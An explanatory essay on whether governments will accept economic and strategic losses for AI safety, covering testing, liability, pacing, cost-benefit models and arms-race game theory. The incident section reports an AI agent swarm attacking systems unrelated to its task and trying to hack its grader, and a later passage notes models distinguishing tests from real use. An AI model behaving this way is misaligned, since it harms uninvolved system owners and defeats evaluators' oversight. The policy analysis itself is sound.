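# Whether governments will put AI safety before economic and political interests

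## What governments are asked to give up for AI safety

In government policy, AI safety means preventing large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether through loss of control, misuse or accidental failure. Some of the measures that researchers and campaigners propose would require a government to give up almost nothing, but others would hold back products, slow economic growth, narrow a military lead or anger companies whose support politicians want. The question of whether governments will accept such losses became more pressing in 2026, when more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for US support for building the means to slow AI development, and at least one head of a leading company called for slower progress.

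Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven frontier models in May 2026, one each from five US companies, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. On that count, only three governments had a domestic frontier company to restrain.

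Lawmakers need a more precise test than "most capable", and they usually choose the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in the AI safety laws of California and New York. Such thresholds quickly become outdated, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by Chinese and foreign experts, defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no fixed number.

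### The harms, and why they cross borders

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as labour market disruption. The case for holding AI back rests mainly on misuse and malfunction. People might use AI to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or AI systems might act against their operators' wishes, in the worst case with no way of regaining control. *Managing AI Risks*, a short consensus paper, had already warned in 2023 of an irreversible loss of human control.

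The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident gave a concrete example of this worry in 2026. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress, describes the incident. Its author, Dario Amodei, is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but it shows why a failure in one country is a problem for others. Software that escapes control in California can attack a hospital in Portugal, and an engineered virus can cross borders just as easily.

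Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. According to an account of the *International AI Safety Report* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some find loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to worry about. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, it may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave its citizens exposed. A finance minister therefore has to weigh a fairly certain loss now against a harm that may never happen.

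### Safety as a global public good

A public good is something that nobody can keep others from enjoying, and one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. Economists call it a global public good when it benefits every country, whether or not that country helped pay for it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples.

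Suppose ten countries suffer from the disease, and each can run a vaccination campaign that costs it $3 billion and saves every one of the ten $1 billion (the numbers are invented). If all ten pay, each spends $3 billion and gains $10 billion, a net gain of $7 billion. But a country that leaves the work to the other nine spends nothing and gains $9 billion. Whatever the others do, each country is $2 billion better off not paying, and if all ten governments work this out, none of them runs a campaign. This is the free-rider problem, known in game theory as the prisoner's dilemma when there are only two players.

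A large enough country has reason to act alone. If a single campaign would save the largest of the ten countries $4 billion, that country will pay its $3 billion even if the others do nothing. Blomquist and colleagues, who take the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, suggest that great powers may behave this way over AI safety, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect everyone else.

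The comparison with vaccination has limits. Nearly any country can contribute to a vaccination campaign, but only the few with frontier AI companies can slow frontier development. Blomquist and colleagues worry that talk of a shared global responsibility could excuse those few from acting. They also point out that safety work and capability work overlap. A technique that makes a model more dependable may also make it more powerful, so a government that shares its safety research may be strengthening a rival, a concern that doesn't arise with a smallpox vaccine.

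### The measures and what each one costs

Restraint is a general term for any government choice to give up or delay a benefit of AI for safety. Proposals for restraint differ a good deal in what a government would have to give up.

**Testing before release** is probably the most familiar request. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation. According to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), outside testers would check models above a computing threshold for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release it judged unsafe. The testing itself is cheap by the standards of public spending. When the UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, according to the London policy institute Chatham House.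 The greater expense comes from holding models back. A model that stays in the laboratory for six months earns nothing in that time, so the country loses some growth and the treasury some tax revenue. The laws that Sexton describes in the EU, California and New York mostly do not go this far. They require developers to publish documents, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. As of May 2026, the US federal government did not regulate the development of frontier models.

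Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a government could accept a delay for testing and still miss a dangerous ability.

**Liability** rules make developers pay for damage after their models cause it, which gives them a reason to be careful without requiring officials to approve the product. A government gives up little money by passing such a rule, and may save some if companies cover damage that taxpayers would otherwise bear. The main risk is political, because companies that face large claims can fund an opponent's campaign or threaten to build elsewhere. Sexton, who wants federal regulation, warns that punitive oversight would drive innovation abroad and hand momentum to China.

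**Limits on training and on AI-run AI research** go further. They are forms of what people in the field now call pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier AI advances without necessarily stopping it. Amodei stresses that training would continue under pacing. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses the word a little more broadly, to include the option of a temporary pause.

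AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes specific limits on how companies use computing power and AI, though the group calls its proposals tentative. In one version, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In another, companies could use AI to do AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors and each generation speeds up work on the next.

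Under the 70% rule, companies would keep selling their existing models, and governments would keep taxing the sales. The country would give up the next generation of models, and with it some future growth and perhaps a military edge, if a rival does not slow down as well. The AI Futures Project argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal from. That reduces the military disadvantage but does not remove it, and the group would let the US relax its limits if China sped up.

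A limit also has to be based on something measurable. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One of the measures would be pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, and notes that the score does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training. A government that wrote only a loss limit into law could therefore accept slower training and still see capabilities rise.

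**An international pacing agreement** would have several states accept such limits together. Each government would mainly give up freedom of action. It could no longer speed up when its own judgement changed, and it would have to let others check what its companies were doing. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements currently politically untenable for both leading powers. In its view, the US has no reason to restrict its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept outsiders examining its models' confidential weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished system.

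Amodei is more hopeful, and argues that coordinated pacing would not require giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. If that is right, the sacrifice is much smaller than it looks. But this depends on coordination, because a government that acts before it knows whether others will follow gives up more. The plan's last step is to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, and Amodei accepts that verifying compliance would be a serious difficulty.

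### Judging willingness from conduct

Governments often say that they take AI safety seriously, but their enthusiasm comes and goes, so it is weak evidence of what they would do under pressure. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, notes that the summit series that began in Britain in 2023 as the "AI Safety Summit" had been renamed the "AI Action Summit" by the time it was held in Paris in early 2025.

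Actions are better evidence of a government's priorities than statements, but an action is informative only to the extent that a government unwilling to put safety first would not have taken it. Suppose that, of a hundred governments, fifty would put safety first even at the expense of their other interests and fifty would not. If all hundred sign a declaration in favour of safe AI, the chance that any given signatory is willing is still 50%. If forty of the willing governments but only five of the unwilling then adopt a rule that would cost them substantial money, forty of the forty-five adopters are willing, or 89%. This is why it is useful to look for promises or rules that make a government lose something it values.

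Four questions apply to any government act. Did the government give something up? Was the act binding, or could ministers drop it when they liked? Was safety the reason for it? Did it last once the government felt the loss?

In a hypothetical country with one frontier AI company, parliament passes a law requiring a public laboratory to test every new model before it goes on sale. The company has to delay a model's release from March to July. The delay costs the treasury $200 million in tax that year, and the company says it may build its next data centre abroad. If the company had already planned to release the model in July, the law would have cost nothing, though it would have looked just as strict.

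It is less clear whether the law binds the government. The industry minister can waive the test "in the national interest" without giving reasons, so one signature would be enough to cancel the law's effect. A law that only a public vote of parliament could suspend would constrain the government more, although parliament could still repeal it.

Foreign models also have to pass the test, and in practice they wait longer for it than the domestic model does. Ministers say the law is for safety, while foreign companies call it protectionist, and both explanations fit equally well.

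The real test of an AI safety law comes in its second year, when, for example, a company in a rival country has released a stronger model, an election is eight months away, and a domestic company asks for a waiver. Refusing the waiver would be better evidence of the government's willingness to put safety first than the original vote was, because by then everyone knows what the government is giving up. A minister who granted it would show that this willingness had lasted about a year.

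Motive is the hardest of the four to establish. A coalition can pass a law that half its members support for safety and the other half for industrial policy, and ministers choose their public reasons to persuade. Suppose that, among the imaginary hundred governments, the costly rule also protects domestic industry, so that thirty of the unwilling ones adopt it instead of five. Then only forty of the seventy adopters, or 57%, are willing, and the rule is hardly better evidence of willingness than the declaration.

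When a policy serves other goals as well as safety, an observer can't tell whether the government would have adopted it for safety alone, and so whether it would survive if the other benefit disappeared. Good advocacy makes this difficulty worse. Whittlestone advises people who work on AI safety to look for policies that also serve other goals, such as improving the government's ability to monitor AI, which is useful for national security and for spotting new technology. This is sensible advice for getting policies adopted, and a law passed for mixed reasons can still protect people well.

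The best evidence of a government's motive comes from cases where safety and its economic or political interests would lead to different decisions. In the invented country, an observer might check whether the army's own models have to go through the laboratory, or what happens to the queue when the domestic company no longer faces a foreign competitor.

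## The argument that safety should come before national advantage

Anyone who asks a government to accept such losses has to explain why they are worth accepting. The case comes in many versions, most of which share four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI could do vast and irreversible harm, in the worst case by killing everyone.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. No company or state can prevent it alone.
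4. Only governments can make rules that bind every developer.
5. So where safety conflicts with national or commercial advantage, the advantage should yield.

Governments usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents, as aviation regulators do when they investigate a crash and change the rules. But nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone, whereas a country that loses a market or a military lead can hope to win it back. Supporters of putting safety first therefore want precautions before there is proof of danger.

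The doubt about companies (premise 3) became more concrete in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a voluntary slowdown, but it was unclear how far the leading companies would go (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, 2026). A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to the others. Walther (2026) concludes in *Tech Companies Can’t Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* that the world cannot rely on a handful of firms to prevent a catastrophe.

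Premise 4 needs qualifying, because one government can bind the companies on its own territory, but binding every developer in the world takes many governments acting together. The premises also don't establish the conclusion, since a danger could be vast, international and preventable only by governments, yet so improbable that avoiding it isn't worth losing a percentage point of growth.

### How much must yield

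Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for the strictest measures. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) after some very long delay. They think its arrival before then would almost certainly mean doom. On that view, economic growth and a military lead count for little, because nobody would survive to benefit from them.

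An online supplement to the book, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, describes how everyone in power expects somebody else to solve the problem. Policymakers in Washington often think the companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry say regulation will solve it.

A much milder version came in March 2026 from the Elders, a group of former national leaders, together with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) rejects the claim that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. But the declaration accepts that AI is "here to stay" and calls for regulation rather than a halt. It also calls for a stronger role for the United Nations and a broader idea of safety that includes surveillance, misinformation and the environment.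 It puts safety first without saying how much growth or power a government should be ready to lose. In New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*, Bengio also says that public awareness is "one of the most important factors" in managing catastrophic risk.

Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown falls somewhere between the two.

Some of the strongest arguments for sacrifice appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In a chapter on how much governments should spend to prevent catastrophes, Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning implies humanity should reduce the risk of extinction even if people now alive had to make extreme sacrifices, a policy they think a democratic government can't adopt. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to other dangers, is enough to justify much more spending.

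### What a lower risk of death is worth

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worthwhile. The figure is a way of pricing small risks. If 100 people each face a 1% risk of death, one of them can be expected to die, and preventing that death is worth $10 million, or $100,000 for each of the 100:

1% × $10 million = $100,000

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this calculation to extinction. American GDP is about $85,000 a person, so avoiding a 1% risk would be worth more than a year of the country's output. But the spending would protect all the years a person has left, and a country could spread it over time. Jones suggests that 5–10% of income a year might be appropriate if the danger is 10 to 20 years away.

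That would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk. To allow for less effective spending, Jones derives a condition for the best share of GDP to spend, *s*:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones sets *V* at 180 because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the country should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

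His full model gives larger numbers. A typical citizen divides income between consumption and safety for ten years and then faces the risk once. In the baseline case, the risk starts at 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

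| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Initial risk 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

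A country spends slightly less on safety when that spending is very effective, because it gets most of the available safety for less money. It also spends less when the spending is ineffective, because there is less safety to buy.

Jones gives a rough test for whether a country should spend anything on reducing AI risk, which multiplies two numbers. The first is what people would pay to remove the avoidable risk, which at baseline is 60% of a year's GDP. The second is the share of that risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, times the number of years available, or 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the product is below 1, the country should spend nothing. The baseline gives 3, but an initial risk of 0.1% would give only 0.3.

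Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. In the United States, 1% of GDP is around $850 per person a year. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which is less than £1 per resident a year.

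The model's weakest input is the effectiveness of safety spending. Economists have evidence about what people will pay to avoid dangerous jobs, but nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Still, the model shows that a risk near 1% would justify spending far more than governments do now, even for people who care only about their own lives, provided that the money reduces the risk somewhat.

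### What growth is worth

Jones's spending model assumes that AI development goes ahead, so it does not directly price a slowdown, where the main loss is growth that never happens. An earlier paper addresses that choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year of use but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

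*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

where *g* is the extra growth, *δ* is the yearly risk and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, another year of AI costs 6% of a year's consumption in expected lives and brings a gain of 10%, so it is worth having. At a 2% risk the loss is 12%, and the best choice is to stop at once.

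With a 1% risk, society should still stop eventually. As people grow richer, an extra dollar means less to them and an extra year of life is worth more dollars. How quickly this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, doubling a person's income adds the same amount of wellbeing whether that person is poor or rich. When *γ* is 2 or more, no income can raise wellbeing above a certain ceiling.

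With *γ* at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. With *γ* at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4% risk. Jones notes that people with low consumption have more reason to gamble than the rich, because extra income is worth more to them. Two governments that agree about the danger could therefore still disagree about how fast to go.

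In a second model in the same paper, society takes a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and the model calculates how high that risk can be before adoption is no longer worthwhile.

| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

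If there is a limit to how much wealth can improve someone's wellbeing, even limitless wealth is not worth a 10% existential risk. That matters because, in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites in his spending paper, the median estimate of that risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But halving the death rate, which in the model means living to 200 instead of 100, raises the acceptable risk to more than 25%. People would accept more risk because they would be risking their lives to gain longer ones, and extra years don't lose value the way extra income does.

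Jones admits that the model leaves out some reasons for caution. One is that safety research might lower the risk while society waits. Another is that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, whereas the model treats the two as equal. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow for growth from sources other than AI and a pause for safety work, and found that these changes weakened the case for accepting high risks.

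### Delay costs lives

Bostrom argues against a long delay in developing superintelligence, mainly because it could help people live longer. He accepts that it could also kill everyone, but he does not think this risk justifies a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who must choose between a dangerous operation and an illness that will eventually be fatal.

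His simplest sum compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. This depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same sum would put the limit at 33%.

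A government can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Starting from 5%, the formula says to launch at once. Starting from 20%, it recommends waiting about eight months, and from 50% a little over nine years. Waiting makes sense for as long as it removes more danger than ordinary deaths add, and ordinary deaths take about 2.5% of people a year in this model.

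In more elaborate versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours building the system quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His numbers provide a much stronger case against a permanent ban than against a limited slowdown, though he would want the slowdown to come late.

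In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the calculation ignores future generations and assumes preferences that few people have. He suspects most people would laugh at the idea of accepting even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

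Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, and argues that concern for grandchildren, which favours delay, roughly cancels out concern for elderly parents. He leaves future generations for later work. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and he says in the paper that it does not imply any particular policy. That is a large concession, because a government would be imposing the gamble even on people who refuse it.

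### The first duty to one's own citizens

The Elders argue that a government's duty to protect its citizens is a reason to put safety before national advantage, because that duty includes protecting them from extinction and they have no other planet to go to. This is a reply to any minister who accepts every premise of the case for safety but refuses to give up national advantage because a government's first duty is to its own people. Jones's calculations support the reply, since his baseline counts only living Americans.

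The reply works best for a powerful country and for the very worst harms. A small state without a frontier company can do little to change the global risk, however much it spends, so if it considers only its own citizens, it will save its money and press the United States and China to act. If a disaster killed people all over the world but not everyone, an American government that counted only Americans would overlook about 96% of the victims.

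A gamble can also look better to people who consider fewer of those affected. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more, because AGI might save them from death and they don't count the loss of future generations. Better safety techniques might do less good than expected, because somebody could launch sooner if the danger were lower.

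### Estimates that nobody can check

The premise of vast harm has many critics. AI researchers supported Coxon's warning about extinction and the Pentagon rejected it, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Lind (2026) also rejects the premise, in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. Jones, by contrast, uses Covid-19 to argue for action, noting that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%.

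Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, criticises the extinction warnings using a method common among risk analysts, who multiply the hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. The exposure here is clear enough, since it could include every human life. But the hazard is just "AI", a word that covers too many things to have a probability, and Benthall asks which outcomes are supposed to be "similarly bad" to extinction. He also notes that the warnings have returned as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought the two companies were partly seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

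A company's motives are weak evidence of whether its warning is true. The vagueness is a problem, especially for anyone who has to write a law, but an uncertain risk isn't necessarily small. A minister might be 90% sure that AI poses no risk of extinction, and think the chance is 10% if that's wrong. The overall risk is then 1%, the same figure used in the $100,000 calculation. On Jones's other baseline assumptions, doing nothing would be justified only if the risk were below roughly 0.3%.

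Some sceptics could defend a number that low. Others accept the danger but question its priority. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms from AI while making sure they understand the existential threat. Even officials who take extinction seriously could therefore give those harms more attention than restraint.

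### Losing to a less careful government

Perhaps the most common objection in politics is that a cautious country will fall behind a reckless or repressive one. This objection accepts the argument's premises and even relies on one of them. If no state can prevent the harm alone, a state that slows down alone may sacrifice its advantage for nothing. Jones's test shows how serious this could be. In his baseline, spending can remove up to half of the risk. If rivals did not slow down and a country's own precautions could remove only a tenth of the risk, the product in his test would fall from 3 to 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

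Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no one can win such a race while the technical problem remains unsolved, because a superintelligence that nobody can control is equally fatal whoever builds it. If they are right, a country loses very little by falling behind, since it would not have survived to benefit from the lead. But a government that believes it could control the system has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of a rival's dominance. Suppose that slowing down would cut the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raise the chance of a rival's dominance by 20. Slowing down would be worthwhile only if the rival's dominance were less than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. Many people would say that it is, since a country can recover from foreign domination, but a defence ministry might disagree.

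A country that is ahead can also slow down without falling behind. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, he estimates the lead at only a small number of months. A longer pause would require rivals to slow down too, and whether they would agree depends on their incentives.

### The danger of state control

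Opponents of state control dispute premise 4. They may agree that only governments can bind every developer, but they deny that governments would use that power mainly for safety. They argue that leaders focus on the next election and their own country, while most of the harm from a global catastrophe would come later and in other countries. Companies may also come to dominate their regulators.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security would push AI work from civilian companies into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less democratic oversight. Enforcing a pause could require a strong apparatus of control, which might move a country towards totalitarianism. A short moratorium might also become permanent, because the people in charge could keep postponing the launch, particularly if they were not very old or very ill and so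 had little to lose by waiting.

The Elders' declaration gives this objection some support. It asks governments to rein in AI, but the harms it lists include mass surveillance and armed forces putting commercial AI into weapons too early, and governments are responsible for much of both.

Supporters of regulation can reply that limiting what companies build is different from handing control of AI to the state. A government could restrict civilian AI, military AI, both or neither. Because armed forces rely on commercial systems, slower commercial progress would probably slow military AI too, unless the state made up the difference with its own programme. Leaving companies alone would also keep power concentrated, since a few executives would make decisions that affect everyone.

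Bostrom thinks an international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective checks, could avoid some of the dangers of a military exemption. But it would make a permanent halt more likely, because development could not continue in any country, and the body enforcing the ban might become oppressive. More limited agreements would carry less of that danger. He suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI when dangerous systems were about to appear, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle.

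## Why rival states find it hard to slow down

Two governments may each be willing to slow down if the other does, but unwilling to go first. Whether both end up slowing down depends on what each would gain by racing, and a simple model shows which quantities matter.

Suppose two rival states each choose between racing to build more powerful AI and holding back. If only one races, it gains a strategic advantage worth *S* and the other loses *S*. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage. Each would lose *L* in a catastrophe, which has probability *p*₀ if neither races, *p*₁ if one does and *p*₂ if both do.

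When the rival holds back, a state can expect −*p*₀*L* from holding back too, and *S* − *p*₁*L* from racing. Racing pays if

*S* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L*

When the rival races, holding back gives −*S* − *p*₁*L* and racing gives −*p*₂*L*, so racing pays if

*S* > (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*L*

In both cases a state compares the advantage at stake with the danger that its own choice adds, which may be much smaller than the total danger. A government could therefore believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still race, because it thinks most of the danger would exist even if it held back.

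As invented numbers, let *L* = 1,000, *S* = 60, *p*₀ = 1% and *p*₂ = 10%. The table gives one state's expected payoff for two values of *p*₁.

| Situation | *p*₁ = 5% | *p*₁ = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | −10 | −10 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 10 | −20 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −110 | −140 |
| Both race | −100 | −100 |

At 5%, a state does better to race whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of −10 if the rival holds back, and −100 instead of −110 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get −100, when they could have had −10 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. At 8%, a state does better to hold back if its rival does, but it should still race if the rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and both states prefer mutual restraint.

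With these numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *p*₁ is between 4% and 7%, and a game of chicken when *p*₁ is below 4%. If *p*₁ is 3%, for example, a state that sees its rival racing would rather stay out (−90) than join in (−100), because a second racer would add most of the danger. But each state would most like to be the only racer (30), so each has a reason to commit itself early so that the other gives way.

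So the answer depends on how much danger one country creates by racing alone. If the main threat is an AI system that escapes its developer's control, one careless country could cause the disaster on its own, and *p*₁ is close to *p*₂. If the threat comes mainly from two armed forces rushing to deploy AI against each other, most of the danger arises only when both race.

Diplomats would need different tools in each case. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so a promise alone is worth little and an agreement has to change the payoffs. At a *p*₁ of 5%, holding back would become the better choice whatever the rival did if racing carried a penalty of more than 20, or if an arrangement for sharing the benefits of AI brought *S* below 40. In the assurance game no penalty is necessary, but each side needs confidence in the other. At a *p*₁ of 8%, a state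 should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to do the same. That is a lot of confidence to have in an adversary, which explains why so many proposals concentrate on verification.

A shared understanding of the danger also matters. If one government puts *p*₁ at 8% and the other puts it at 5%, the second will race, and the first will race too because it expects this.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

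Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, reach a similar fork with a slightly different model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Exactly one of two countries will build it first and receive *A*, while the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. A country that keeps to a careful pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

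(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game if the cost is greater than the left-hand side. If first place is worth 100, second place 40 and *x* is 0.3, for example, the left-hand side is 12, so any shared cost above 12 makes mutual restraint stable.

The report assumes that one accelerating country creates as much risk as two, so *p*₁ equals *p*₂. This assumption rules out the game of chicken and makes the conditions for an assurance game easier to meet. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racing countries were more dangerous than one.

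They also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. When AGI seems far away, these interim earnings matter most, and restraint can last if careful development earns more along the way than haste does. As AGI seems closer, the final prize counts for more. If that prize exceeds the shared cost, restraint becomes harder to sustain just when people are likely to want it most.

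*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher published in August 2026, argues that the danger is already great enough for an assurance game. It answers people who say that the United States must build superintelligence because China will do so otherwise. In its model, only the system that arrives first matters, and that system causes doom with a fixed probability. Let *W* be the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss from doom. Racing against a rival who has paused is a mistake once the probability of doom exceeds

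*W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how much a country values not losing. Fear of defeat gives a country a reason to race only if it expects the other side to race.

That is a useful correction to a common argument, but the result depends on how leaders compare victory with doom. A reader of the essay replied that a ruler who hopes AI will bring a vastly longer life may value winning very highly. If winning were as good as doom is bad, the threshold would rise to 50%. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of doom at 10% or more, and Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech. These statements don't show what probability the American or Chinese government would use, or how much either would value winning.

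### How much safety a racer gives up

States can choose how carefully to race as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of how carefully to race, and most later work builds on its model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

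A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the safety level at which no team could do better by changing its own choice, given what the others do. They do this for teams that know nobody's skill (not even their own), teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's.

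For *n* teams that know nothing, the probability of disaster is

1 − *μ* / (*en*)

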